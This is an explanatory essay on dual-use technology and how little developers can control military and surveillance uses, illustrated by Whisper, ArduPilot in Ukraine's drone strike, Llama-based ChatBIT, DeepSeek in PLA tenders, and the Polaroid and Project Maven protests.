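# Dual-use technology and the limits of developer control over military and surveillance uses

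## What dual use means and who stands between a developer and a use

Dual-use technology is technology that serves both civilian and military purposes. Nuclear technology is the textbook case because it generates power and also yields fissile material for weapons. Software is a less obvious example. Armies and intelligence agencies now use speech recognition, cloud storage, drone autopilots and language models that companies and volunteers first built for other users. Some developers, meaning the people or organisations that build a technology and first release it, object to these uses. They prohibit them in their terms, turn customers away, occasionally cut one off, and say publicly that their product is not for war or spying. The effect of such a statement depends on what the developer can still see and change after release, which is often very little with general-purpose software.

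### Two senses of the term

According to *Is open robotics innovation a threat to international peace and security?* (Righetti and Boulanin, 2026), the US Office of Technology Assessment coined the term "dual use" in the 1990s for technologies that underlay weapons of mass destruction but also had peaceful purposes. The term has since acquired two meanings.

Export law distinguishes between civilian and military uses. EUR-Lex's *dual use export controls*, the official summary of the EU's 2021 export regulation, defines dual-use items as items, including software, that have both civil and military uses. The American definition, in *"Dual use" and other types of items subject to the EAR* from the US Commerce Department's export-control bureau (BIS), includes uses related to terrorism and weapons of mass destruction alongside military ones.

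Life scientists tend to draw the line between benefit and harm instead. Research on a virus may lead to a vaccine or a weapon, and it hardly matters whether the person responsible is in the military. The World Health Organization's definition, which Riebe, Schmid and Reuter (2026) reproduce in *Creative Uses of IT*, covers research that has a clear intended benefit but could easily be misapplied to do harm. US AI policy adopted this sense. *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), draft guidance from the US standards institute NIST, defines a "dual-use foundation model" as a large model trained on broad data that performs well, or could easily be modified to perform well, at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. Its examples are chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, powerful cyberattacks, and evasion of human control.

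Civilian uses can be harmful and military uses can be beneficial, so the two senses of "dual use" do not always match. A model that generates sexual images of children does grave harm without any military involvement. Ten Holter and Wolf-Bauwens (2026), in *Dual-use, quantum technologies, and responsible innovation*, give the example of a quantum-based brain scanner that checks service personnel for damage from blasts. This is a military use, but few people would want to deny soldiers the scan. They conclude that "dual use" describes how a technology can be used but cannot settle whether it should be used that way.

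From here on, "dual use" describes technology that serves both civilian purposes and military or surveillance ones. This definition follows export lawyers' usage, but it names surveillance explicitly because police and border agencies, rather than armies, do much of it. It leaves open whether a given use is wrong.

The choice of definition has practical consequences. In *Mind the Gap*, Khlaaf, Myers West and Whittaker (2024) argue that the policy debate's heavy focus on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons has drawn attention away from military uses that already exist, namely intelligence, surveillance, target acquisition and reconnaissance. They have a point, because a developer could check a system against every example in the American definition, find no problem, and still be supplying one that helps select bombing targets.

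One might object that almost anything has two uses. Kanetake, a scholar of export control, gives the example of a golf club, which can be sporting equipment or a bludgeon, and answers that export law deals only with the distinction between civilian and military uses. Riebe and colleagues report a sharper objection for software, the researcher Lin's argument that information technology does not belong in the same class as physics, chemistry and biology because communication and information are general-purpose and do no direct harm. Lin seems right about harm, but being general-purpose makes the developer's position worse, since there is no distinct military version to withhold.

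### Why general-purpose software is easy to redirect

A general-purpose system is a product built to perform a broad function, such as transcribing speech or recognising objects, rather than to serve one customer or task. Four properties make it easy to redirect to other uses.

A dual-use system can perform the same function in civilian and military settings. Hickey points out in *The GPT Dilemma* (2024), written at OpenAI, that a language model for customer support can do intelligence analysis, and that a model for commercial logistics can manage military supply. His measure is convertibility cost, which includes the research, special hardware, testing and integration with existing defence systems needed to turn a civilian capability into a military one. More general models have lower convertibility costs. A system's categories can also carry over to a new use along with its code. *Crisis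 Governance at the Joints* (2026), a study of drone swarms for disaster response, gives the example of a flood-mapping system that may later support border surveillance, where a label for people in need of rescue may come to mark a security threat.

Software can be copied for almost nothing, and if the code is public, people can download it without placing an order that the developer could refuse. Ukrainian drone makers, for example, did not need permission to build attack drones around Betaflight, an open-source flight controller. A reactor builder, by contrast, receives an order for each expensive new reactor and can refuse it.

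The law has trouble with components that are harmless on their own but may not be when combined. Under the Council of the European Union's *Guidelines on the export of cyber-surveillance items under Article 5* (2024), a video camera that watches a public space is not a cyber-surveillance item. The same camera could be part of one if it works together with AI or big-data software, because the whole system may meet the definition.

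A customer with its own data can often adapt an AI system without the developer by fine-tuning it, which means training the finished model further on a smaller set of examples. Khlaaf and colleagues observe that AI systems have no distinctive hardware or software that a government could restrict without also restricting ordinary computing. Systems differ from one another in what they have learned, and the army holds the data relevant to military purposes.

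Accounts differ on how much work this last step takes. Khlaaf and colleagues say that neural networks cannot solve tasks outside their training data, which is why AI companies work with armed forces to fine-tune commercial models on military data. Hickey thinks general models carry over to new domains at low cost. Each is probably right about a different kind of model. *The LLM Mirage* (2026) gives the example of a crop-monitoring model, which needs substantial retraining or redesign before it can identify military targets. The paper therefore does not count the model as weaponised, whatever its latent potential. A current language model needs far less adaptation to summarise an intelligence report. Someone other than the original developer can do the work in both cases.

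Software is the easiest part of a military capability to redirect, but the whole capability is still difficult to build. NIST notes that serious harm usually takes a chain of tasks, and that a model helps with only some of them; the rest may need physical infrastructure or a means of distribution.

### One example: four parts, two systems

Consider a company that handles customer calls in several languages and wants its supervisors to be able to check them. It needs four things.

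1. A transcription model turns each recording into text.
2. A translation model puts the text into the supervisors' language.
3. Cloud storage keeps the audio, the text, the caller's number and the time of the call.
4. A search tool lets a supervisor type in a phrase or a phone number and get back every call that matches.

An intelligence agency could run the same four parts, in the same order, on recordings of intercepted calls without changing any code. A supervisor who enters a customer's number to read the history of a complaint performs the same operation as an analyst who enters a suspect's number to read a month of private conversation. The two uses differ only in factors outside the software: where the audio came from, whether the speakers knew about the recording, which numbers someone enters, and what happens to the people whose calls the search returns.

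The first two parts already exist as a single free download. In September 2022, OpenAI released Whisper, a model that transcribes speech and translates it into English. About a third of its training audio was in languages other than English. Across many varied datasets, it made 50% fewer errors than specialised models, without being tuned for any of those datasets. It did not beat the specialised models on LibriSpeech, a well-known benchmark of read English. Its accuracy on varied audio makes it suitable for both call centres and intercepted calls, where lines can be bad and accents mixed. Later work made the model cheaper to run in bulk. According to *whisper large v3 turbo*, the Hugging Face download page for one later version, cutting the decoding layers from 32 to 4 made the model much faster with a small loss of quality.

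OpenAI's *Model Card* for Whisper, which describes the model's abilities and risks, warns that wider access to speech recognition "could enable more actors to build capable surveillance technologies" or scale up existing surveillance, because fast, accurate transcription makes large volumes of audio affordable to process. The warning was sound, but it gave OpenAI no way to tell which downloads would be used for surveillance.

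Could any of the four suppliers work out the purpose from its own part? The maker of a downloadable transcription model sees nothing after the download. A storage company sees an account, a volume of data and a bill, and a large bank also stores a great many calls. A company that hosts the search tool might see the queries, but names and phone numbers are what call-centre staff search for too. (The dispute over Microsoft's cloud and Unit 8200, an Israeli signals-intelligence unit, concerned storage of this kind.)

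The equipment that captures the calls is the one part that would reveal the system's purpose. According to the Council of the European Union's guidelines, general-purpose technology can go into interception systems, but mass interception relies on specific components, such as specialised chips that raise the number of communication sessions a system can process per second. Export lists include such systems. However, the supplier of the capture equipment doesn't need to deal with the other four suppliers, whose products look like the billing, marketing or "quality services" software that the same guidelines treat as ordinary commerce.

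### From developer to end user

A developer often never meets the person who uses its product. It may supply its technology to an integrator, a company that builds the technology into a larger system and sells that system to a buyer, possibly through a reseller. The end user is the agency, unit or person that operates the system. Downstream use is any use of the technology after it leaves the developer. In the speech example, the chain might look like this.

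| Party | Its role | What it usually knows | What it can change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Trains and releases the transcription model | How the model works and where it fails; the name of a direct customer, if there is one | The model, the form of release, the terms |
| Cloud provider | Stores the recordings and may run the model | The account holder and the volume of data; the content only if contract and encryption allow | Access to the service |
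| Integrator | Joins the four parts into one system | The whole design and the buyer's specification | Instructions, retraining, data connections, safeguards |
| Reseller | Sells the finished system, perhaps abroad | The buyer's name and stated purpose | Whom it sells to; little in the product |
| End user | Runs the searches and acts on them | The real purpose, the source of the audio, the consequences | The data, the search terms, the settings |

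Parties at the top of the table know the most about the model, those at the bottom know the most about its use, and little of this knowledge passes between them. *AI Supply Chains* (2025) explains that no single party controls the whole pipeline, and that a company building on someone else's model cannot probe it as it would its own. Developers, in turn, have a limited view of how their models are used. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (2026) describes this limit as the "accountability horizon", a term from Cobbe and colleagues for how little each party can see beyond the firms it has contracts with. A developer that sells to an integrator can read the integrator's contract but has no similar view of the integrator's customers.

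With language models, a developer may be unable to see even the instructions its model is given. A system prompt is a set of standing instructions that an organisation places before whatever the user types. Several organisations in a chain may each add one, and *Position is Power* (2025) points out that each can see only its own. An integrator could use a system prompt to make the translation model flag every mention of a meeting place, and a developer that had released the model for download would see no change in its own copy.

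Some of the ignorance is a business choice. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) suggests that individual suppliers keep knowledge of risks to themselves most likely for reasons of commercial confidentiality, which a contract could in principle override. Other risks arise only when the parts interact and appear once somebody uses the system, so no supplier can report them in advance. The interception system's risks are of this second kind. A developer that says it did not know may therefore well be telling the truth, and an outsider learns more by asking what the developer arranged to find out.

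*Mapping the AI Supply Chain* also cites a 2023 study by Widder and Nafus, which found that guidelines for responsible AI often assume a central control that engineers in such supply chains do not have.

### How far the product itself gives the purpose away

The speech example is hard to judge because every part of it is general-purpose. Spyware that secretly opens a stranger's phone is much easier to judge, and so is an IMSI-catcher, a device that intercepts mobile traffic and tracks nearby phones. Both are made for surveillance, so their developers can hardly claim to be surprised when customers use them for it. Under the European test, covert surveillance must have been the main purpose of the product's development and design, but it need not be the only possible use. The purpose of weapons software is also clear.

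Products that a company customises for an agency fall in between, and they cause much of the confusion in public arguments. The underlying product may be entirely ordinary. For example, ROS, a widely used open software toolkit for robots, began as a civilian project and now has a military counterpart, ROS-M. But customising requires a specification, often the agency's own data, and tests against the agency's tasks, so whoever does the work learns what the system is for. A developer that does this work can no longer honestly say it only makes general-purpose tools, though it may still not know the system's purpose if an integrator did the customising instead.

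The boundaries are unclear. Facial recognition unlocks phones and also searches stored video for a face, and the Council of the European Union's guidelines leave the second use to case-by-case examination. Advertising a product for covert surveillance is one clue the guidelines offer, and an outsider can check for it without seeing any code.

### The means of control

A developer has a few ways to keep its product out of uses it rejects. It can choose the form of release: open weights, which anyone can download, run and retrain; a hosted model, which customers reach over a network and which stays on servers the developer controls; or something in between, such as access for approved organisations only. It can set terms, usually in a usage policy that says what customers may not do; Boston Dynamics, for example, prohibits arming its general-purpose robots. The developer can also screen customers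 before a sale and build in technical limits, such as leaving out a capability or geo-fencing, which restricts a product's operation to permitted places. It can monitor use and withdraw the service from a customer that breaks the terms. Righetti and Boulanin recommend most of these measures to roboticists as ways to limit risk while keeping some openness. But monitoring and withdrawal require a working connection to the product. A developer has no such connection to a model file on someone else's computer, and it may have none to a classified deployment, a copy running on a government's secret networks, even if it sold the government that copy.

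## Tracing how civilian technology reaches armies and surveillance agencies

A developer that wants to keep its product away from armies and surveillance agencies has to work out how they could obtain it. Often they can do so without dealing with the developer, by reading a published paper, copying public code, retraining a downloadable model, or buying chips from a reseller in a third country.

Outsiders usually can't work backwards from a finished weapon because, as Garcia and Katirai (2026) note in *The Weaponization of Computer Vision*, too little about military products is public unless a whistleblower comes forward. Researchers therefore look for indirect evidence in patents, contracts and lists of sponsors. The developer can start more easily because it knows what it has released. It can list every item and ask how an agency would get it, what the agency would have to add, and where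 evidence of the use might appear.

| What leaves the developer | How an agency could get it | What the agency must add | Where evidence may appear |
|---|---|---|---|
| A research paper | Reads it, or buys from a company that did | Engineers, data, a working product | Patents that cite the paper; sponsorship; advertising |
| Source code | Downloads it | Hardware, integration, testing | User forums; footage; captured equipment |
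| Model weights | Downloads them | Its own examples for retraining; computers to run the model | Research papers; procurement notices |
| Chips and devices | Buys through distributors and resellers | Design and assembly | Wreckage; trade records |

Righetti and Boulanin suggest rating each entry on such a list by multiplying a score for likelihood of misuse, from 1 to 3, by a score for severity, also from 1 to 3. A result of 1 or 2 may need no action, while a score of 9 requires drastic measures. Likelihood depends on how mature the work is and how it is released, because a tested software package takes much less effort to misuse than a theoretical paper. Software for coordinating swarms of robots would score higher than software for a surgical robot. They also advise consulting other people, since an engineer may not know enough about warfare to guess what an army would want.

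A score of this kind does not measure whether the military could have managed without the product. A product's marginal gain is the difference between what a military can do with it and what it could have done with the next best alternative, allowing for extra time and cost. This gain may be very small even for a product an army uses every day, if another would have worked as well.

### Published research

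Kalluri, Birhane and colleagues (*Nature*, 2025) traced research in computer vision, the branch of AI that interprets images, into patents. They analysed more than 19,000 papers from the CVPR conference between 1990 and 2020, and more than 23,000 patents that cite those papers, according to Nature Asia's press release (2025). In a random sample they read by hand, 90% of the papers and 86% of the patents involved extracting data about people. The number of papers cited in surveillance-related patents rose fivefold from the 1990s to the 2010s.

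404 Media's *How the "Surveillance AI Pipeline" Literally Objectifies Human Beings* describes the method used in an earlier version of the study, which covered fewer patents. The team coded 100 papers and 100 patents by hand, then scanned the rest automatically for words on their own list of surveillance terms. In that version, 68% of the hand-coded documents dealt specifically with human bodies or body parts, and 1% dealt only with things other than humans. The hand coding mattered because authors in this field often write "object" when they mean a person, which a word search would miss.

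The Week's *5-fold surge in research linked to surveillance-enabling patents study finds* (2025) quotes Birhane as concluding that the study had found "pervasive and normalised surveillance". The percentages support a narrower claim, since extracting data about people includes detecting pedestrians so that a self-driving car can avoid them. Soldaini, a co-author, replied that such cars still film people without their consent and that police have asked for the footage. That is true, but it is mostly an argument about who keeps the video. A patent also doesn't show that anyone built the product or that an agency bought it. The fivefold rise is in the number of papers, during decades when the whole field was growing fast.

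An earlier count with a much stricter definition reached a very different figure. In *Trends in AI Research for the Visual Surveillance of Populations*, Acharya, Langenkamp and Dunham (2022) searched about 260,000 English-language computer-vision papers from 2015 to 2019 for six tasks, including face recognition, crowd counting and person re-identification (finding the same person again in other footage). Only 5.5% of the papers mentioned any of the six, and that share hardly changed over the period. The count left out general-purpose tasks such as object detection, which appeared in roughly half of the papers from 2019.

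Both figures can be right because they measure different things. Kalluri and colleagues measured how much of the research could help someone watch people, while Acharya and colleagues measured how much of it addresses tasks closely tied to watching people. Neither study measured how often agencies used the results. The difference between the two definitions is a decent guide to which surveillance uses a researcher can foresee. Someone who works on person re-identification can hardly miss the surveillance use, but someone who works on removing noise from images, which improves both wedding photos and security footage, may learn of it only when a patent cites the paper years later.

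Sometimes the evidence is available earlier. In 2020 a workshop at another leading vision conference, ECCV, ran a competition to make face recognition less biased by gender and skin colour. It drew 151 participants and more than 1,800 submissions. Garcia and Katirai report that AnyVision, an Israeli facial-recognition company, provided the prizes and labelled the images. Its main clients include Israeli authorities, and its systems operate across the Occupied Palestinian Territory. Face recognition is less accurate for people who are not white, so a company that monitors Arab communities had an interest in reducing the error. The entrants may have been thinking only about fairness, but they could have looked up the sponsor before taking part.

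Garcia and Katirai then checked 469 companies and research institutes that had sponsored the three main vision conferences between 2004 and 2024. They found military ties for 29% and surveillance ties for another 15%, and about a third of the sponsors with such ties did not advertise them. This is a useful but crude warning sign, because it counts a whole conglomerate for one defence contract. Garcia and Katirai acknowledge that it cannot show that any particular research was used in any particular system. It can also raise false alarms, because military bodies such as NATO fund work on clearing landmines, including a project in which drones film trained honeybees as they gather over traces of explosive.

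By offering €2,000 in prizes, AnyVision got a lot of skilled work on a problem it cared about, although nobody has shown that a winning method went into its products. Its own engineers could have done the same work, but more slowly and at greater cost. Published research generally helps a company in the same way, by saving it time and money. It seldom provides a capability that nobody else has, because rivals can read it too. Withholding one paper would also seldom make much difference, because researchers at Chinese institutions alone wrote more than a third of the visual-surveillance papers that Acharya and colleagues counted.

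### Open-source code

ArduPilot is free, volunteer-maintained autopilot software that can steer drones and many other vehicles. Chris Anderson, a former editor of *Wired*, started it in his basement with Jordi Muñoz and Jason Short, about 18 years before Ukraine used it to attack Russia's bombers.

On 1 June 2025, Ukraine's security service used small drones to attack air bases deep inside Russia in Operation Spider's Web. *Battlefield vibe coding and the open source future of drone warfare* (Hamill, 2025) reports that the operation took 18 months to plan and reached targets almost 2,500 miles from Ukraine. The drones were probably modified versions of cheap commercial models. According to Chatham House's *Ukraine's Operation Spider's Web is a game-changer for modern drone warfare* (2025), they navigated with ArduPilot, which let them continue along their paths autonomously. President Zelensky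 reportedly put the damage at up to 40 aircraft, while the US estimated about 20 hit and 10 destroyed.

The attack surprised the founders. 404 Media's *Ukraine's Massive Drone Attack Was Powered by Open Source Software* reports that Anderson wrote "Crazy" under footage of it. Short said he would never have predicted it and had "just wanted to make flying robots".

The software's developers had expected something like the attack for years. ArduPilot's developer code of conduct (2018) commits members of the development team not to "knowingly support or facilitate the weaponization of systems using ArduPilot". They may not modify the code for that purpose, or knowingly design or test weapons that run it. The project can reject a contribution or ban a contributor. The developers knew that none of this applies to a stranger who downloads the code. In a forum thread that predates the attack, *To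 what extent is this ecosystem used in military cases?*, one developer acknowledged that people were using ArduPilot as a weapon in numerous conflicts and said the team could do little except refuse to support or advertise such uses.

Another contributor to the thread pointed out that ArduPilot supports hobby contests in which drones drop fruit or bags of flour on a target, and that the calculation for aiming a bag of flour also works for a bomb. The developers knew the software could be used this way, even though nobody outside Ukraine's security service could have known about the operation. Another warning was that armed groups such as the Islamic State have been using commercial drones and open-source control software for almost a decade, as Righetti and Boulanin note.

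The maintainers have mostly responded by keeping their distance. When a user asked how well the software stood up to electronic warfare in Ukraine, a reply in *Does anyone know how well ArduPilot stands up against EW?* said that the project takes no part in any war and won't discuss military matters. More recently, the project extended its rule to AI coding assistants, which ArduPilot's contribution guidelines prohibit from generating code that supports weaponization. This approach keeps purpose-built weapons features out of the official version, but that version still includes the navigation Ukraine needed.

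Other open-source projects have made the opposite choice. In 2026, the Dronecode Foundation, which supports open drone software, hosted an event where engineers from 14 companies built seven working integrations of MAVLink-Military, a military version of a common language for drones and their controllers. *Dronecode Hackathon Demonstrates Cross-Vendor MAVLink-Military Integrations* (Widdows, 2026) reports that government representatives watched the demonstrations.

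Ukraine would probably have found another autopilot if ArduPilot had not existed. It has engineers, a large drone industry and other open software, including Betaflight. ArduPilot saved it development time and gave it code that hobbyists had been testing for nearly two decades. No autopilot could help with the hard parts of Spider's Web, which were keeping the operation secret for 18 months and getting short-range drones close enough to the airfields. Amanda Brock, who heads the open-source industry body OpenUK, told Hamill that Russia could use ArduPilot too. If so, the software made drones cheaper for both sides without giving either a lasting lead.

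### Open weights

The best-known military use of a model with open weights is ChatBIT, a tool that six Chinese researchers described in a June 2024 paper. Some of them were from institutes under the Academy of Military Science, the leading research body of the People's Liberation Army (PLA). They built ChatBIT on Llama 2 13B, an early version of the language model that Meta lets anyone download. According to a Reuters report in The Japan Times (2024), they meant it to gather and process intelligence and to support operational decisions.

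Chinese researchers built the chatbot ChatBIT by fine-tuning Meta's Llama model on about 100,000 records of military dialogue, according to The Decoder's *Chinese military adapts Meta's AI model despite licensing restrictions*. Their paper did not specify exactly what the chatbot was for. Meta responded that its terms prohibited military use, but by then Llama was already on other people's computers. The public learned about ChatBIT only because the researchers wrote about it.

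A small team reported using a modest dataset to adapt Llama to a military task, which fits Hickey's view of convertibility costs. Khlaaf and colleagues could fairly reply that the team still needed military data, and that a research paper is weak evidence that a tool works in the field.

Chinese military buyers have since moved to a Chinese model. DeepSeek, which also publishes its models' weights, now appears in military tenders (public invitations for suppliers to bid). Reuters found a dozen PLA tenders from 2025 that indicated the use of DeepSeek and one that mentioned Qwen, Alibaba's rival model (Taipei Times, 2025). *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems* (Cheung and Lau, 2025) describes PLA experts who want to integrate DeepSeek across the whole chain from surveillance to command. Cheung and Lau found dozens of procurement documents over six months in which buyers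 explicitly requested tools based on DeepSeek. These are a tiny share of military buying, since the procurement platform posts around 25,000 notices a day, but Cheung and Lau still consider them significant and say that some pilots have begun.

The requests go well beyond office work. One was for a DeepSeek-enabled command system for a group of unmanned vehicles, according to the Emerging Technology Observatory's *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute*. The security company Recorded Future (2025) reports that a Chinese defence contractor claimed to have supplied the PLA with a DeepSeek-based model for analysing public information. Tenders show what a unit wanted, and contractors have reasons to exaggerate, so neither kind of evidence shows how well the systems perform or whether soldiers rely on them.

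DeepSeek itself may never appear in the contract, because any contractor could download an open model and act as the integrator. *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion*, a report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, examined 2,857 AI-related contracts that the PLA awarded in 2023 and 2024. State-owned companies and research institutions with long-standing military ties still led the field, but many others were among the 1,560 organisations that won contracts.

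Much less is publicly known about American use of open models. Righetti and Boulanin say only that the US military reportedly uses Llama too, which suggests that the same release can serve two rival armed forces.

Meta could have foreseen military use in general, and its terms suggest that it did, but it had no way of learning about a specific project before somebody disclosed it. DeepSeek could learn of some projects from public Chinese procurement notices that name its models. It didn't respond to Reuters' questions about military use, and Reuters' reporting doesn't mention any public objection from the company. Its case is therefore good evidence of how armies adopt open models, but not of whether an unwilling developer could stop them.

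The move to DeepSeek also suggests that Llama gave the PLA a head start of limited value. In 2024 the ChatBIT team got a trained model for free and could skip the most expensive step. About a year later, military buyers were asking for a domestic model by name. Profit's *Chinese researchers develop AI model for military use* quotes William Hannas, an analyst at CSET, who doubted even in 2024 that anyone could keep China out, because its best scientists collaborate so much with American ones. Still, a year's head start can be useful, and a military without strong AI companies at home would gain far more from a free model than China did.

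### Civilian hardware

Hardware can't be copied, so every chip in a weapon came from a factory and passed through somebody's hands. Hardware also leaves the best evidence. Ukraine's military intelligence service takes apart captured and crashed Russian weapons and publishes its findings on a website called War & Sanctions. DroneXL (2026) describes 3D models of drones that let visitors zoom in on a circuit board and read the manufacturer's name on each chip.

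As of August 2026, the service had identified 5,816 foreign components in 202 Russian weapons systems, according to LB.ua's *DIU identifies more than 5,800 foreign components in Russian weapons* (2026). The total covers parts from all foreign countries, although news reports often describe them as Western. DW reports that most come from the United States and China. About 137 are listed as German.

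The total is growing because investigators are opening more weapons, and it does not show whether more parts are reaching Russia. In March 2026 it stood at 5,534 components in 190 weapons, an increase of 282 components and 12 weapons. That is about 24 components for each new weapon, slightly below the overall average of 29. The total also includes some repeated entries. For example, the website listed 12 Dutch parts in Shahed attack drones, but some were duplicates and the parts fell into four types.

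The parts in a single weapon can be more informative. An Iskander ballistic missile that Russia fired at Kyiv Oblast on 10 July 2026 contained more than 140 foreign components, 62 of them American, according to Euromaidan Press' *62 of the 140 foreign parts in this Russian missile were American*. Most were made recently, which means that somebody is still supplying Russia despite export controls. Older parts could have come from stocks that Russia bought before the full-scale invasion of 2022.

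Much civilian technology reaches armies through intermediaries. The Jamestown Foundation's *Russia Sustaining War Machine Despite Western Sanctions* reports that Ukrainian intelligence has documented 6,000 companies that trade with sanctioned Russian arms makers. About 4,000 are Chinese, including firms in Hong Kong, and the others are in places such as Türkiye, the Gulf states and India. One Dutch national registered a company in Türkiye, Redwing Metal, to re-export components and machinery. The manufacturer of such goods might see only an order from a Turkish metals firm.

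Before 2022, a company that made ordinary transistors could honestly say that it did not know they would end up in a missile. That is harder to say now, because a manufacturer can look itself up on War & Sanctions, find the exact part, and try to match the markings to its sales records. This comes too late to keep that part out of a weapon, but it may identify a distributor that the manufacturer should stop supplying.

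Some foreign parts are easier for Russia to replace than others. Russia has replaced the Dutch components in its Shahed drones with Chinese and Taiwanese ones, according to Militarnyi's *Russia Replaces Dutch Components in Shaheds with Chinese and Taiwanese Ones*, which also reports that the drones still contained American and European parts made in 2025. The Iskander's navigation system looks more dependent on American parts, which make up 78% of its microelectronics according to B4Ukraine's *78% of Iskander Navigation Microelectronics Are US-Origin*. B4Ukraine, which campaigns for stronger sanctions, argues that governments should concentrate on components that a particular weapon can't work without, and stop trying to block every shipment of electronics. This seems sensible, although a high share of American parts doesn't by itself prove that no substitute exists.

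### Would the military have managed without it?

Developers often say that if they hadn't supplied a technology, someone else would have. The cases above suggest that this is often true of a single supplier but much less often true of all suppliers together. The maker of any one of the 62 American parts in the Iskander could probably point to a competitor with a similar chip. But Vladyslav Vlasiuk, Ukraine's sanctions commissioner, says that Russia could not build its weapons without foreign parts. He may be right, though he has an obvious interest in saying so. If each developer measures only its own contribution, each will conclude that it makes no difference, even if their combined contribution does.

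The answer also depends on the user. A state that can't use one autopilot can adopt another or pay people to write one, but a militia may not have that option. Righetti and Boulanin point out that only a few well-resourced actors can produce nuclear or biological weapons, while any motivated group can assemble a mobile weapon from open designs and shop-bought parts. Open robotics code therefore probably adds a good deal to a small armed group's capabilities but little to a major army's, so a developer that worries mainly about the Pentagon or the PLA may be focusing on the users who need its code least.

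Before releasing a model, a developer can partly estimate how much it would add to an intelligence agency's capabilities. The developer can give the same task, such as summarising intercepted messages in a particular language, to its own model and to the best one already available for download. If the results are about equal, releasing the model gives the agency little that it lacks. If the new model is much better, or runs on far cheaper computers, the agency's gain comes from the release. The comparison goes out of date as other models appear, and it can't show what an agency might achieve with secret data.

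Even a good estimate of the gain doesn't establish whether it is bad. Brock defended Ukraine's use of ArduPilot by arguing that Russia would have used the bombers to kill Ukrainians. Some ArduPilot users agree with her. One wrote approvingly in the forum about people who fly it to defend civilians, though the code of conduct makes no exception for them.

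## Deciding which uses to refuse, and whether a developer should decide

A developer has to decide which military and police uses of its product it objects to. It could turn away every military customer, or rule out particular uses, such as weapons or mass surveillance, and sell for everything else. ArduPilot's volunteers refuse to help with weapons but leave the code open to people who build weapons. At the permissive end, a company can accept an "all lawful uses" contract clause, which lets a government use a product for anything the law permits.

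Arguments about which uses to refuse often confuse whether a use is wrong with whether the developer should be the one to prevent it. Someone can think a bombing campaign is unjust and still not want software executives to decide which campaigns go ahead.

### Wiener, Polaroid and Project Maven

Soon after the Second World War, a guided-missile researcher at an aircraft company asked the mathematician Norbert Wiener for a copy of a paper Wiener had written for the US government during the war. In *A Scientist Rebels*, Wiener (1947) publicly refused. Scholars customarily share information with anyone who seriously asks for it, but Hiroshima and Nagasaki had convinced him that doing so "is not a necessarily innocent act". He thought that spreading information about a weapon made its use practically certain, and that guided missiles could only kill foreign civilians indiscriminately and would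 protect nobody at home.

Wiener didn't expect his refusal to stop the project. As he told the man who wanted the paper, the government owned it and could hand over a copy, so he described his refusal as a protest "pro forma". *Pure Science* (Fenwick, 1947), an article for a socialist newspaper, called the refusal honourable but "of limited utility". Wiener's forecast was also partly wrong, since armies now use guided missiles to shoot down missiles heading for cities.

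At Polaroid, employees raised the objection. In 1970, two Black employees, Ken Williams and Caroline Hunter, discovered that South Africa's government was using the company's products to make passbook photographs, according to African Activist Archive's *Polaroid Revolutionary Workers Movement*. Black South Africans had to carry a passbook at all times or face prison. Science for the People's *Polaroid Fires Workers* identified the equipment as Polaroid's ID-2 system and estimated that there were 15 million passbooks.

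The Polaroid Revolutionary Workers Movement, which Williams and Hunter founded, issued its demands on 8 October 1970. According to Science for the People's *Actions at Polaroid*, it wanted Polaroid to leave South Africa completely, announce this in the United States and South Africa at the same time, and give its South African profits to liberation groups. The company refused to meet the group, according to a leaflet by the movement. The movement called a worldwide boycott on 27 October.

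Polaroid said it would not sell the ID-2 to the South African government, but this promise had very little effect because the company kept supplying its distributor, Frank and Hirsch. Science for the People pointed out that Frank and Hirsch resold the system to the government. Polaroid fired workers over the campaign and left South Africa only in 1977, after proof came out that the distributor was still selling to the state.

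Google's employees got a faster result over Project Maven, a Pentagon programme launched in 2017 that used machine learning to help analysts interpret images from a fleet of 1,100 drones. Google won a contract that September and tried to conceal it behind another contractor, ECS Federal, according to The Intercept (2018). Executives later played it down as a $9 million deal, although the company expected the work to grow to $250 million a year.

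The news broke in March 2018. *Google Renounces AI Work on Weapons* (Castelino, 2018) reports that about 4,000 employees signed a letter of protest in April and a dozen resigned. The signatories asked Google to cancel the contract and adopt a policy that neither it nor its contractors would ever build warfare technology. "We cannot outsource the moral responsibility of our technologies to third parties," they wrote (Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, *Over 4000 Google employees oppose development of machine-learning software*, 2018).

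On 1 June, Diane Greene, the head of Google's cloud business, told staff that the company would not renew its Maven contract when it ended in March 2019. Accounts differ on what else she promised. Bloomberg News' *Google petition threatens Pentagon cloud contracts* (2018) quotes an email to the signers saying that Google "will not pursue similar DoD contracts", but sources told The Intercept that it had made no commitment to forgo other military AI work. Google's later conduct fits The Intercept's version better. The protest ended Google's role in Maven, but the Pentagon continued the programme with other contractors.

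### The case for refusing

According to the argument from complicity, a supplier that knows what a customer will do with its product is partly responsible for any resulting harm, even if it didn't want the harm and wasn't the main cause. The obvious reply is that knowledge alone can't be enough, because otherwise a baker who sells bread to a barracks would be complicit in whatever the soldiers do. The argument therefore needs some measure of how close a supplier's contribution is to the harm.

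Google offered a reasonable way to judge how closely a developer contributes to a harmful use in the AI principles it published in 2018, after the Maven protest. It said it would consider how closely a product's main purpose relates to the harmful use, whether the technology is unique or widely available, how large its effect would be, and whether Google is supplying a general tool or building something custom. By these standards, the maker of a downloadable transcription model is a distant contributor to the call-search system described earlier, while an engineer who retrains the translation model on intercepted calls is a close one. People can agree on these judgments and still disagree about how close a contribution must be before a developer should refuse to make it.

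Responsibility is harder to assign when many people contribute to an outcome. The political theorist Dennis Thompson called this the problem of many hands in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* (1980). He argued that so many officials contribute to a government's decisions that it is difficult even in principle to identify who is morally responsible for the outcome. Blaming whoever is at the top is unsatisfactory because senior officials often had little to do with the decision. Blaming the whole organisation treats the official who objected the same as the one who pushed the policy through. Thompson preferred to judge each person separately, by asking whether that person's act or omission helped cause the outcome and whether ignorance or compulsion excuses it.

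His test applies fairly well to a chain of suppliers. Neither the developer nor the integrator can excuse itself merely by pointing to the other. But the test depends on what each party knew or should have found out, and in a classified deployment the developer's staff may never learn how their work was used. *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts* (Nolan, 2026) quotes one Google DeepMind researcher as saying that "the things I've pushed to improve might be used in very different ways".

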